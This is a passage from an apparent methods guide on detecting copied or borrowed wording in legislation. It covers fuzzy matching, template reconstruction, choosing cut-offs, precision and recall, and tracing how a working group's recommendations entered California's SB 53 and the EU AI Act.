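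In newer programs, the filter itself is designed to detect short passages. FindMyText stores a selection of hashed word runs with their positions. If a paragraph starts at character 2,000 of an advocacy paper and at character 50,000 of a law, every run in that paragraph will be about 48,000 characters further on in the law. Scattered common phrases won't have a constant distance like this, so the program looks for chains of runs that do. Olsen and colleagues indexed 171 million web pages in under two hours on a computing cluster. For comparison, the alignment step in *STEREO* (2021), a search for reused text in 4.2 million scientific publications, took three and a half months of computing time even after a filter had removed most of the pairs.

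### Comparing sentence by sentence

Comparing documents sentence by sentence is a convenient way to find out how much of a template a bill kept, and which parts. Pham and colleagues split the AI bills and the three model bills into sentences and scored pairs of sentences with a partial fuzzy ratio from RapidFuzz, a free software library.

The ordinary fuzzy ratio starts from the number of single characters that someone would have to delete or insert to turn one string into the other. If that number is d, and the two strings have m and n characters, the ratio is

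1 − d / (m + n)

usually written as a percentage. The two versions of the compute clause have 71 and 74 characters. Turning one into the other takes 13 deletions and insertions, so the ratio is 1 − 13/145, or about 91%. The three-word Jaccard ratio for the same pair was 0.15, which shows how much more forgiving a character-based measure is.

The partial ratio measures how closely the shorter string matches the best-fitting stretch of the longer one, so a template's sentence can still score close to 100% when a drafter has joined it to another sentence. Pham and colleagues counted a template sentence as present in a bill if the partial ratio was at least 80%. They compared only sentences of ten words or more, which excludes headings and fragments that could easily match by chance.

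They also used these scores to plot the sentences of the Lawyers' Committee's model bill against those of the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. High scores form an almost unbroken diagonal line, which means the act follows the model bill nearly sentence for sentence and in the same order. The line breaks only where the model bill has a title on data security that the act left out. That omission would have slightly lowered an overall similarity score, but the score would not have shown which part was missing.

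The tolerance that makes the fuzzy ratio useful can also mislead. Changing 10^26 to 10^25 in the compute clause lowers the threshold by a factor of ten, yet the two versions are still 99% similar. The partial ratio ignores extra text in the longer string, so a bill can copy a template's sentence, add "unless the agency grants an exemption" at the end and still score 100%. Someone should therefore read each high-scoring pair, because the two sentences may differ in legal effect.

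Sentences can also be awkward units for comparing bills. A legislative section is often one very long sentence with many numbered parts, which a program may treat as a single sentence in one state's file and as a dozen in another's. Local alignment avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on sentence boundaries.

### Reconstructing a template that nobody has published

All of these methods need both texts, and lobbyists don't always publish theirs. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (Burgess, Giraudy and Adar, 2016) describes LobbyBack, a program that takes a group of similar bills and infers what the text behind them probably said. It works in three stages.

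It first groups the bills. For each one, it picks the 100 most distinctive runs of four to eight words, searches for other bills that contain at least half of them, and links the bills it finds. It then looks for tightly connected groups in the network and keeps only the earliest bill from each state, so that a state that reintroduces the same bill every year doesn't get extra weight.

Next, it splits the bills in a group into sentences and puts similar sentences together. The researchers kept common words such as "shall" and "may", which many text programs discard, because the difference between them can decide whether an agency is required to act or only allowed to.

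Finally, it lines up the versions of each sentence word by word and takes the word that more than half of them use. For example, if three of five states wrote "greater than 10^26" and two wrote "more than 10^26", the reconstruction would use "greater than". Where no word has a majority, it leaves a slot with the alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, "The Department of { Motor Vehicles, Transportation } retains the rights to".

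LobbyBack found 4,446 groups of bills with shared text among 571,000 state documents. Of 1,846 published model bills, 360 matched a group. When the researchers tested LobbyBack's reconstructions against 122 model bills, the results were moderately accurate, averaging 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For each of those 122, the bills contained close copies of more than half of the model's sentences, so a lightly used model bill would probably be harder to recover. LobbyBack also doesn't restore the order of the sentences.

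Reconstructing a template by majority vote gives the most widely copied wording, which isn't necessarily the first. If the second state to adopt the template edits a sentence, and four more states copy that state's version, the edited sentence wins five votes to one.

A reconstruction also can't show who wrote the text, or even that there was a template. Several states may, for instance, have adapted their laws to the same new federal statute. The "Stand Your Ground" laws on self-defense are a harder case. *Lobbyists' model legislation unmasked* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2016) attributes the similar laws in about two dozen states to a shared author, ALEC, but Burgess and colleagues note that ALEC had modeled its draft on Florida's law. A reconstruction from the later laws would resemble both texts, so the comparison alone could not separate ALEC's part in spreading the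 wording from Florida's part in creating it.

For AI bills, the method would have been most useful before the Workday template leaked. A reporter with only the six state bills could have found the "controlling factor" sentence they shared and asked the sponsors where they got it, but would have needed the sponsors to name Workday.

### Choosing a method

| Question | Method | What it tends to miss |
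|---|---|---|
| Does this distinctive phrase or number appear anywhere else? | Exact search for short fragments | Any edit inside the fragment |
| Is this new bill a near-copy of one we already know? | Jaccard ratio on word runs | A short text inside a long one |
| Which bills are about the same subject? | Cosine similarity | Whether they share any passage |
| Did part of this paper end up in that law? | Local alignment | Short clauses, which get low scores |
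| Which parts of a template did a bill keep or drop? | Fuzzy matching of sentences | Small changes with a large legal effect |
| Do these similar bills point to an unpublished template? | LobbyBack | Who wrote it, and which wording came first |

The filters are necessary only for large collections. Comparing the ten versions of SB 53 with 50 possible sources for one clause involves 500 pairs of documents, which an ordinary computer can align in full. A filter would save little time here and might remove the one relevant pair. A sensible order is to align every pair, search separately for short clauses and numbers, and then read the best matches.

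None of these methods will find a proposal that a drafter has completely rewritten. The Legislative Influence Detector, for example, treats a synonym like any other mismatch. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) belongs to a different line of work, which trains models on pairs of bill passages that people have labeled by how similar they are.

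## Setting the cut-off, removing standard legal wording and counting errors

Most programs that compare texts produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before a pair counts as a match. A high cut-off misses copies that a drafter edited heavily, while a low one lets in bills that merely sound alike. Researchers describe these errors with two figures. Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that the program reports:

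precision = true matches reported / all matches reported

recall = true matches reported / all true matches

Raising the cut-off usually improves precision. It can never improve recall, and normally lowers it.

### A cut-off of 80 out of 100

In 2019, USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of copied bills in Congress and all 50 states. Reporters compiled more than 2,100 model bills, and the two newspapers' program compared them with nearly 1 million bills, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018. To save computing time, it compared a model with a bill only if they shared a subject keyword, such as "guns" or "abortion", and scored the pair only if they also shared a run of at least six words. The score, from 0 to 100, depended on the length of the longest shared run, the number of shared runs of five or more words,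 and the number of shared runs of ten or more words.

The newspapers counted only bills that scored 80 or higher. They found at least 10,000, of which more than 2,100 became law. According to the Center for Public Integrity's account of the method, the investigators estimated that another 10,000 bills scoring below 80 were also likely copies, but matched less of the model bill's text. By that estimate, the cut-off caught only about half of the copies. The estimate excludes bills that reworded a model bill, which the program could not detect.

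A strict cut-off made sense for a newspaper, because each match it published was a public claim that a named legislator's bill was copied. A legislative aide looking for near-copies of one template loses little time by reading a few false matches, so the aide should set the cut-off lower.

Joe Walsh, who created the Legislative Influence Detector, reviewed the investigation and praised the score as easy to explain. But the published method gives no precision figure, so readers can't tell how many of the 10,000 matches were wrong. Interviews with sponsors don't show how many were wrong either. Half of the more than 50 sponsors reporters asked said they knew they had sponsored model legislation. Five insisted that the bill was their own work, even though several passages were nearly verbatim copies. Such denials are weak evidence of a false match, because sponsors often don't know where a bill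 came from. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, was stunned to learn that he had sponsored 72 copied bills. Pennsylvania members recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's wording and who wrote it.

### A cut-off tested against human judgment

Wilkerson and colleagues had people read a sample of matches before they chose a cut-off. Their program had produced about 4 million alignments between sections of congressional bills. From those that involved the final text of the 2010 health care law, they took the top half and drew 3,400 at random. The matching text ranged from 42 to 24,790 characters, with a median of 288. Two of the researchers and a graduate assistant sorted the alignments into six categories, which they worked out as they went along:

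| Category | What the two passages have in common |
|---|---|
| Clear match | The same policy idea, beyond doubt |
| Likely match | Probably the same policy idea |
| Same topic, different idea | A general subject, as with education subsidies for nurses and for dentists |
| Different topic | A similar power or duty on another subject, as with education subsidies for nurses and for engineers |
| Boilerplate | Standard provisions, such as those that set up a commission or require a report |
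| Junk | Mostly short fragments, often incomprehensible |

Clear and likely matches together made up about 16% of the sample. Passages with different policy ideas made up another 15%, and boilerplate was the largest category. The coders agreed more than 90% of the time on whether a pair shared a policy idea. They counted an idea only if they could understand it from the passage, so they probably missed some obscure ones, such as an amendment that deletes words from an old statute without quoting them.

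The researchers then trained a program to remove standard legal wording and used logistic regression to turn each pair's alignment score into a probability that the pair shares a policy idea. They set the cut-off at a score of 1046. At 2 points per matching character, an unbroken match needs 523 characters, or roughly 85 words, to reach it. An exact copy of SB 53's compute clause would score only 142.

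To test the procedure, they trained it on 2,900 of the alignments and tried it on the other 500, and repeated this 1,000 times with different splits.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 89.6–94.0% |
| Precision | 65.0% | 55.1–74.3% |
| Recall | 97.3% | 95.4–98.8% |

The accuracy figure is the least informative of these. Only 16% of the sample were true matches, so a program that answered "no" every time would have been right 84% of the time. It is easier to see what the other two figures mean as counts. If the same rates held across all 3,400 alignments, the program would find about 529 of the 544 true matches and miss 15, but it would also report about 285 false ones. (The paper calls the missed matches Type I errors and the false ones Type II, which is the reverse of normal usage.)

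The recall figure also covers only the top half of the passages that the program had aligned, because the coders saw no others. If a drafter had completely rewritten an idea, or had copied too few words for the pair to pass the initial filter, the pair couldn't count as a miss.

### Why most false matches were boilerplate

Wilkerson and colleagues found that most of their false matches were boilerplate that their program had failed to remove. In congressional bills, boilerplate includes provisions that authorize spending, set up commissions, require reports, adjust amounts for inflation or protect whistleblowers. Drafters often copy such provisions almost word for word, so they get high scores, and raising the cut-off does not reliably remove them.

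The program that removed boilerplate was a support vector machine, which learns from labeled examples to separate two classes. It caught 91.1% of the boilerplate, and 76.5% of what it labeled boilerplate was boilerplate. Because boilerplate was the largest category in the sample, the roughly 9% that the program missed still accounted for most of the false matches.

The researchers therefore gave the program more examples. They grouped the alignments from the whole Congress into clusters of similar text, read through the clusters that contained at least 50 sections, and tagged the boilerplate. They also coded another 2,000 alignments with scores above the cut-off. In the final procedure, they kept a pair only if it passed three checks:

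- Its score was above 1046.
- It contained "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended".
- The retrained program did not classify it as boilerplate.

The check for legal terms excludes almost none of the shared policy ideas, since 99.7% of them contained such a term, compared with 70% of the other alignments. The paper gives no new precision figure for the retrained program, so the 65% describes the earlier version.

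A filter trained on these examples would work badly on AI bills. Wilkerson and colleagues treated provisions that set up commissions as boilerplate, but Pham and colleagues found that roughly 30% of the AI bills they collected focus on establishing task forces. The filter might well discard the main provision of those bills. Similarly, whistleblower protection may be routine in a spending bill but could be one of the advocates' main demands in a law on AI developers. Tracing AI legislation therefore requires labeled examples from that legislation.

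*Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* used a simpler filter, a list of section headings that usually introduce boilerplate. Dropping the text under those headings removed 26,055 of 175,736 subsections, or about 15%. Such a list is quick to make and easy for others to check, but it also removes any unusual clause placed under a standard heading. The researchers also dropped subsections of 30 words or fewer, which could remove a short definition containing a compute threshold.

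### Giving rare wording more weight

Instead of deleting boilerplate, a program can give common wording less weight. A standard weight for a phrase is

w = log₂(N / n)

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the phrase. In a collection of 1,804 bills, a phrase that appears in all of them has a weight of 0, a phrase in half of them has a weight of 1, and a phrase in only seven has a weight of about 8. Rui Kaneya, a reporter who worked on the 2019 investigation, gives similar advice for manual searches in the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*, which is to concentrate on highly technical phrases.

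Linder and colleagues applied this idea to whole alignments. They compared the vocabulary of each alignment with that of 1,000 others chosen at random, and reduced its score accordingly:

adjusted score = S × (1 − c)

S is the original score and c is the alignment's average cosine similarity to the 1,000 others. An alignment with a score of 100 keeps 90 points if c is 0.1, but only 40 if c is 0.6. This lowers the scores of passages like New Jersey's "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly", which can align with the openings of bills from other states. The method needs no hand-labeled examples and doesn't require classifying each passage as either boilerplate or substance. The researchers said they could not tell whether it works better than a trained filter.

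Frequency alone can't identify boilerplate, because a successful template becomes common too. If thirty states copy one definition of an automated decision tool, its phrases may look like boilerplate. Counting phrases in older bills, or in bills unrelated to AI, helps tell the two apart. A phrase that was already common in 2015 is probably boilerplate, but one that was absent then and appears in thirty AI bills ten years later is worth investigating.

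### What the filtered matches showed about the health care law

After filtering, Wilkerson and colleagues had 1,207 policy ideas shared between the health care law and earlier bills. These linked 312 of the law's 432 substantive sections to sections of 204 earlier bills. (The paper's discussion gives the number of bills as 232, without explaining the difference.) Of the law's sections, 124 matched a bill published before the first of the four main reform bills that fed into the law.

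Even if a third of the matches were false, the count of 312 sections would probably not fall much, because sections had nearly four matches on average and each needs only one correct match to count. The number of bills is less certain. Outside the four main reform bills, the researchers counted 433 aligned sections in 200 bills, or about two each, so a bill could drop off the list if a couple of its matches were false.

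The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, keeps its own list of bills related to each law, which provides an outside check on the program. It listed thirteen for the health care law, and the program found eight of them. The researchers say the program was right to leave out the other five, because two proposed mortgage help for service members, two came after the law had passed, and one had no significant content in common with it. This result is reassuring, though it rests on only eight bills.

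The cut-off of 1046 was less reliable outside health care. In each Congress, members introduce hundreds of nearly identical bills to suspend import duties, and two may differ only in the few characters that give a textile fiber's thickness. Such a pair gets a very high score even though the bills cover different products. Across the whole Congress, about 44,000 alignments exceeded the cut-off. The researchers kept the 3,860 that linked the introduced version of a bill to another bill that later became law. They then removed boilerplate and several subject areas, including trade, public lands and appropriations, leaving 2,474 alignments.

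### Why rare borrowing produces so many false matches

Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of documents that are true matches. Suppose that 20 of the 1,804 bills in Pham and colleagues' collection borrowed from a certain template. Suppose also, using invented error rates, that a program has a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so it wrongly flags 2% of the bills that did not borrow.

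The program finds about 19 of the 20 bills that borrow text. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 1,784 bills, or about 36. Only 19 of the 55 flagged bills borrow text, so precision is about 35%, even though the program misclassifies only about 2% of all bills.

In general, if b is the share of bills that truly borrowed, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

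If 16% of the bills had borrowed text, matching the share of true matches in Wilkerson and colleagues' sample, the same program would have a precision of about 90%. A precision figure from a sample with a high share of true matches therefore can't be applied to all of a legislature's bills.

Real borrowing may be about as rare as in the illustration, at around 1% of bills. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group with state bills from 1995 to 2013. It estimated that 10,370 introduced bills (about 0.8% of the total) and 1,573 enacted bills (about 0.7%) derived from those proposals. The 10,000 copies in the 2019 investigation are about 1% of the bills it searched. Both studies relied on programs that make errors, so these figures are estimates.

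A stricter cut-off can improve precision a great deal when borrowing is this rare. The table below continues the illustration, again with invented error rates:

| Cut-off | Recall | False-positive rate | True matches | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 2% | 19 | 36 | about 35% |
| Medium | 80% | 0.2% | 16 | 4 | about 80% |
| High | 50% | 0.02% | 10 | fewer than 1 | about 97% |

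For 1,804 bills, the low cut-off is probably best, because one person can read the 55 flagged bills and discard the false matches. With a million bills, as in the 2019 investigation, a false-positive rate of 2% would produce about 20,000 false matches, which is too many for most teams to read.

### Coding a sample by hand

In a real trace, nobody knows the error rates in advance, so people have to read a sample of pairs and decide which are true matches. In *Learning Bill Similarity*, nine annotators first labeled 200 pairs together until they agreed on how to apply the rules. Two of them then labeled each remaining pair separately, and a third settled any disagreement. After the team removed boilerplate, the first two annotators had agreed on 4,056 of 4,571 separately labeled pairs, and the researchers had to decide only 21.

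Simple agreement can be misleading when most of the answers are "no", because two careless coders will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. In a sample like Wilkerson and colleagues', two coders who each said "yes" to a random 16% of the pairs would agree about 73% of the time. An agreement rate of 90% would therefore give a kappa of about 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good, but weaker than the 90% figure suggests. In *Learning Bill Similarity*, where coders chose among five degrees of similarity, kappa was 0.81. It fell to 0.76 when the researchers included boilerplate, which suggests that people find boilerplate hard to judge too.

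Coders can estimate precision by reading a modest number of randomly chosen matches. If they check 100 and find 65 correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 74%. They should not see the scores while they work, because the scores could sway their judgment.

Recall is much harder to estimate because the missed matches are scattered among everything the program rejected. In the illustration, 1,749 bills fall below the low cut-off. If coders read 100 of them at random and find no borrowing, the true share could still be as high as 3%, or about 50 missed bills, more than twice the number of borrowers assumed for the whole collection. Reading mainly the bills just under the cut-off is more efficient because misses are most likely there. Researchers can also plant edited copies of the template in the collection and count how many the program finds, though this tests only the kinds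 of editing they thought of.

### Checking scores against known relations

Linder and colleagues avoided hand-coding by comparing their scores with links between bills that others had already recorded. Their test with the National Conference of State Legislatures' topic tables used 1,000 bills from 34 tables, which gave about 490,000 pairs of bills from different states. In 6% of these pairs, both bills were in the same table. Pairs scoring above 100 were very likely to share a table, but most pairs that shared a table scored lower, so precision was high and recall was low.

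The area under the precision-recall curve combines performance at every cut-off into one number, with 1 as a perfect result. On this measure, local alignment scored 0.17, cosine similarity 0.15 and random guessing 0.06. The 0.17 is low, but the test counts a pair from the same table as a miss even when there was no copied passage to find.

The other two tests used relations between states and between legislators. Where earlier research had found that one state tended to adopt policies after another, the total alignment score between the two states' bills was about 46% higher. Pairs of bills whose sponsors had similar ideologies were also more likely to have very high scores, although their median score hardly differed from that of other pairs. These results are good evidence that high scores generally indicate similar policies, but they don't give an error rate for individual matches.

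A trace of AI bills can include a similar check. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 is known to follow the Lawyers' Committee's model bill, so a program that doesn't rank the Act among the closest matches to that model isn't working properly.

### Reporting several cut-offs

Because any cut-off is partly arbitrary, it is worth showing whether a finding survives a change in it. Linder and colleagues did this when they asked whether Republican legislators in different states introduce more similar bills than Democratic legislators do. They counted the share of same-party pairs above each of five scores. A ratio below 1 means that high scores were more common among Republican pairs:

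| Score above | Democratic pairs | Republican pairs | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.8% | 59.2% | 0.98 | 0.97–0.98 |
| 100 | 0.433% | 0.656% | 0.66 | 0.62–0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.0130% | 0.0119% | 1.09 | 0.90–1.29 |
| 5,000 | 0.0006% | 0.0013% | 0.46 | 0.26–0.79 |
| 7,000 | 0.0002% | 0.0006% | 0.41 | 0.16–0.86 |

Four of the five cut-offs support the claim about Republicans, but a paper that used only one could have found either no clear difference or a large one. At 1,000 there is no clear difference between the parties. At 7,000 very similar bills are more than twice as common among Republicans, but that result rests on roughly 120 Republican pairs and 40 Democratic ones, out of more than 20 million for each party.

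A study of a few dozen AI bills can publish the score of every bill near the cut-off. Connecticut's bill, on which Pham and colleagues disagreed with The Record, would then appear as a borderline case in both analyses.

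## Tracing reworded proposals and explicit citations

The scores described so far all depend on shared words, so they can miss an idea that a drafter has reworded, as in California's SB 53. In their report for the governor, Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to consider the "external verifiability" of any threshold, because outsiders can measure some quantities but not others. The law directs a state department to aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The idea is the same, but the only run of two or more words that appears in both the clause and the opening sentence of the report's advice is "external verifiability", and a drafter could easily have changed that too.

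Researchers can look for cases like this by comparing what passages mean, or by looking for places where officials name their sources.

### Comparing meanings

A **sentence embedding** is a list of numbers that a trained language model assigns to a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A program compares two lists with the cosine formula used earlier for word counts. If each list is scaled to length 1, the formula reduces to

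similarity = Σ uᵢ·vᵢ

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the numbers in position i of the two lists. The output is a single score, close to 1 for passages that the model treats as nearly equivalent. The score doesn't show which ideas the passages share, or whether they agree.

An **entailment model** takes two passages and gives the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The order of the passages matters. "Developers must publish all their test results" implies "developers must publish some safety information", but the reverse doesn't hold. This is useful when a law adopts only a weaker form of a proposal.

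A **language-model judge** is a general-purpose model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, that receives both passages and written instructions. It can return a yes or no, a score, or a list of the duties the passages share. The instructions can include the rule that human coders would follow, such as counting a pair only if both passages put the same duty on the same kind of company. But the model's answer can change with the phrasing of the instructions, and its explanation can be fluent even when the answer is wrong. Researchers who use one should test it on pairs that people have already coded, and publish the instructions and the model's version.

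All three tools can match reworded text, which makes false matches more likely among documents on the same subject. Nearly every paper on frontier AI discusses testing, incidents and thresholds, so two papers can get a high similarity score even if neither contains a proposal from the other.

*Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* gives a sense of how often passages with similar embeddings have no policy idea in common. From congressional bills of 2009–10, the study randomly drew pairs of passages with embedding similarities between 0.85 and 1. After boilerplate was removed, 4,721 pairs remained. Human coders judged that 2,417 of them (51%) had no policy idea in common and that only 28% were identical or almost identical. The 0.85 cut-off was therefore much less strict than it sounds, though a newer embedding model might do better, since the one used dated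 from 2019 and had not been trained on legislation.

### The 2021 bill classifier

To build a better classifier, the same researchers trained several language models on 3,305 of the labeled pairs and tested them on 944 others. Coders had labeled each pair as identical, almost identical, related (more than half of the text in common), partially related (less than half) or unrelated.

The F1 score combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Averaged over the five categories, the best models had an F1 score of about 77 out of 100, and local alignment scored 38. The comparison somewhat disadvantages local alignment, which had to sort pairs into five categories using a single number.

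Labeling was slow, so the team also made artificial pairs by taking a passage and swapping words, substituting synonyms, and deleting or inserting chunks of text. Training a model called RoBERTa on 10,000 of these before the human-labeled pairs raised its score from 76.8 to 79.9. The average hides large differences between categories:

| Category | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Identical | 96.9 |
| Almost identical | 77.6 |
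| Related | 76.3 |
| Partially related | 51.9 |
| Unrelated | 97.1 |

The model performed worst on pairs in which a bill keeps one or two ideas from another and changes the rest. These pairs matter most for tracing reworded proposals, and human coders also agreed on them least often.

RoBERTa's advantage over alignment also shrank on data from another study. The researchers tried both methods on 1,091 pairs of sections that Wilkerson and colleagues had coded for their study of the 2010 health care law. RoBERTa put 52% of the pairs in the correct category out of four, and alignment 43%. The two methods were almost equally good at ordering the pairs from weakest to strongest, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.57 with the human ratings. RoBERTa therefore added little for someone who only wants a ranked list to read through.

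Neither test provides much evidence about complete rewrites. The categories depend on how much text two passages share, and the artificial pairs were scrambled copies, which don't resemble a lawyer's rewrite of a think tank's recommendation.

### Lobby papers and the European Parliament

In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) looked for members of the Parliament and lobby groups whose views converged, using data from the 2014–2019 term. The texts they compared resemble each other much less than two bills do.

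The researchers downloaded 766,437 PDF files from the websites of registered lobby groups and kept the English ones. A simple classifier picked out 48,970 position papers from 2,558 groups. In a test on 200 files, 95% of the files it picked were position papers, but it found only 39% of the position papers in the sample. The researchers compared the papers with 51,432 speeches, machine-translated into English where necessary, and a large set of amendments. A language model summarized each paper and speech in a few sentences.

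For each pairing of a member with a lobby group, the program compared every speech with every paper and kept the highest similarity as the pairing's score. One version first used an entailment model to remove any speech and paper that were more likely to contradict than to support each other. A speech welcoming the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transferring personal data to the United States, had a similarity of 0.904 with a position paper urging the European Commission not to adopt it. A speech and a paper that both supported a new European pension product scored 0.916, so no sensible cut-off would have separated the agreement from the disagreement.

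Suresh and colleagues could validate their scores only indirectly, because no list of confirmed links between members and lobby groups existed. They checked whether high-scoring pairs had retweeted each other or had met. The retweets gave 8,754 links, while the meeting records came from the following term and covered only 125 re-elected members. The best methods had an AUC (area under the curve) of about 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen linked pair had about a 77% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unlinked one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

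One of the study's baselines ignored the content of the texts and still reached an AUC of 0.72 for meetings, which makes the figure of 0.77 less impressive. It multiplied the number of position papers a group had published by the number of amendments a member had proposed. Busy lobby groups tend to meet busy members, and this may explain much of the apparent success of any such method. The entailment filter hardly changed the AUC, but it removed misleading pairs that a reader would otherwise have had to discard.

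The low base rate is a problem here too. The researchers chose a cut-off that caught 32.5% of the retweet links and wrongly flagged 5% of the unlinked pairs. They had Twitter accounts for 666 members and 1,676 groups, which makes about 1.1 million possible pairs. At those rates, the program would flag roughly 2,800 pairs with a retweet link and 55,000 without one. Some of the 55,000 surely agreed on something, since a member and a group can agree without retweeting each other, but a flag is little more than a reason to read the two texts.

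Suresh and colleagues wrote that a link meant a probable convergence of views and did not imply that the lobby had influenced the member. They published results only for groups, to avoid harming individual reputations. Their score ignores dates, so a speech could match a paper that a lobby group wrote a year later.

Both studies used older models. Newer models will probably misinterpret fewer passages, but they won't provide the missing list of confirmed links.

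### Applying this to the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is a natural target for this kind of comparison. Companies, campaign groups and national governments argued over it for years, in documents that rarely share sentences. Three kinds of document are the most useful:

- Position papers state what an organization wants, usually with reasons and sometimes with draft wording.
- Tabled amendments show the text that named members of the Parliament wanted to change, next to their replacement.
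- National delegations' comments show what each government asked for in the Council, where the member states negotiate. Many become public only through document requests or leaks.

A researcher should first break each document into individual requests, such as "exempt models whose weights are public", because comparing whole documents would mostly show that they are all about the AI Act. Rival amendments to the same article repeat most of its text, so the researcher should compare the changes they make. Their full texts may be nearly identical even if one adds an exemption and the other deletes it.

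Suresh and colleagues gave a language model the old and new versions of an article and asked for a sentence that a lobby group wanting the change might write. The model correctly identified a change from "shall" to "should" as turning a requirement into a recommendation. It tended to invent details when an amendment deleted an article or added a new one, because it had too little context. The team therefore used only 88,853 of the 104,996 amendments in its source data. That restriction would be a problem for the AI Act, because lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Researchers would have to read those amendments themselves or give the model the surrounding articles and the sponsor's explanation.

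The next step is to put the requests in date order and follow each one through the drafts. If the researcher has the drafts and the participants' comments, the same procedure works for the Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The 2026 law that amended the Act poses another problem. When dozens of companies and several governments all ask for something simple, like a later deadline, the request has too little detail to show whose version the drafters used.

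Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, studied the Code with more traditional methods, using lobby papers and interviews. They concluded in 2025 that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting and that this weakened the rules. The interviews are good evidence of access, because participants know who was invited, and the lobby papers are good evidence of what the companies wanted. It is less certain that the companies' access weakened the rules, because governments and some of the drafters may have wanted the same changes for their own reasons. A fair comparison would also need to include the companies' failed requests and those of civil society groups.

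### Following citations

Officials sometimes name their sources. Citation tracing means following these references back to the cited documents and checking what the officials took from them. It can find ideas that no longer share any wording with the original, and the citation gives direct reason to think that someone involved knew of the work.

Statutes seldom have footnotes, but some begin with findings, in which the legislature explains why it is acting. Committee analyses, which staff write to explain a bill to members before they vote, are usually more informative. These analyses often cite sources by page and may reprint letters from supporters and opponents.

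Researchers need to date such letters because they can describe an earlier version of the bill. The September 2025 Senate floor analysis of SB 53 covers the text of 5 September. It reprints a letter in which supporters praise the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers, a power the bill no longer included. In another letter in the same document, opponents criticize a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which the bill had dropped by July.

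Overton, a commercial database, collects policy documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks and links them to the research they cite, so it can quickly list the documents that mention a paper. The totals are harder to interpret, because a citation in another think tank's briefing can count as a policy citation, and a passing mention counts as much as one that explains a clause. An automatic search may also miss a reference in running text, such as the mention of the California report in the findings of SB 53.

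### One recommendation in SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned that report after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener. A draft came out on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was already before the legislature, so researchers can sort its versions into those from before and after the report.

The advice about thresholds is a good recommendation to follow, because it is specific. Bommasani and colleagues listed three practical considerations for choosing one. The enacted law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and lists factors that it must take into account. Three of them correspond to the report's list, in the same order:

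| Consideration in the report | Factor in the law |
|---|---|
| "Determination time": some quantities are measurable earlier than others, and developers can prepare better if they know early that a rule covers them | Whether people can tell "before beginning to train or deploy a foundation model" that the law will cover them |
| "Measurability": quantities differ in how complex they are to measure | "The complexity of determining" who is covered, with simpler determinations preferred |
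| "External verifiability": outsiders can measure some quantities but not others | "The external verifiability of determining" who is covered |

The dates fit. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), a copy of the bill that the archive collected on 5 March, has no such factors and covers only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), the bill passed the Senate in May with its earlier language, and Wiener expanded it after the final report. The three factors were in the 8 July version, three weeks after the report's release.

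The public record also connects the two texts. In an analysis of the July version that Plural links to, staff of the Assembly's privacy committee explained which developers the bill should cover by quoting the passage of the report that names all three considerations, with its page number. They wrote that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three co-sponsors, and its allies made the connection more directly in their letter in the floor analysis, writing that the Attorney General would update the definition "while considering the same factors described in the report".

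The order of the list, the unusual phrase, the dates and the co-sponsor's statement together make borrowing very likely. The two earlier works that Bommasani and colleagues cited at this point in their report are also worth checking, because a drafter might have taken the considerations from one of those instead. The co-sponsor's letter makes that less probable, but it doesn't identify who wrote the clause.

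Whether the report influenced the provision is a separate question, and the answer differs by part. The report recommended that lawmakers keep a way to change thresholds, but SB 1047 had already proposed a board that could do so, so the idea of updating the definitions could well have returned without the report. The three factors probably would not have been in the law without it, or at least not in this form.

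The three factors also lost legal force. Under the July version of the bill, the Attorney General would have weighed them when issuing binding regulations. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology weighs them when writing recommendations, which the Legislature can ignore. Comparing only the text of the factors would miss this change, because their wording hardly changed.

### Citations that mainly lend authority

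SB 53 refers to the report more prominently elsewhere, but those references show less about its influence. In the findings, the Legislature declares that the working group behind the report "has recommended sound principles". A few lines later, it repeats one of those principles word for word, in a 24-word sentence about aligning incentives and building "a robust and transparent evidence environment". That sentence is the law's closest match to the report's wording, and any text-matching program would find it, but it requires nobody to do anything. The reworded advice is in a clause that has at least some legal effect.

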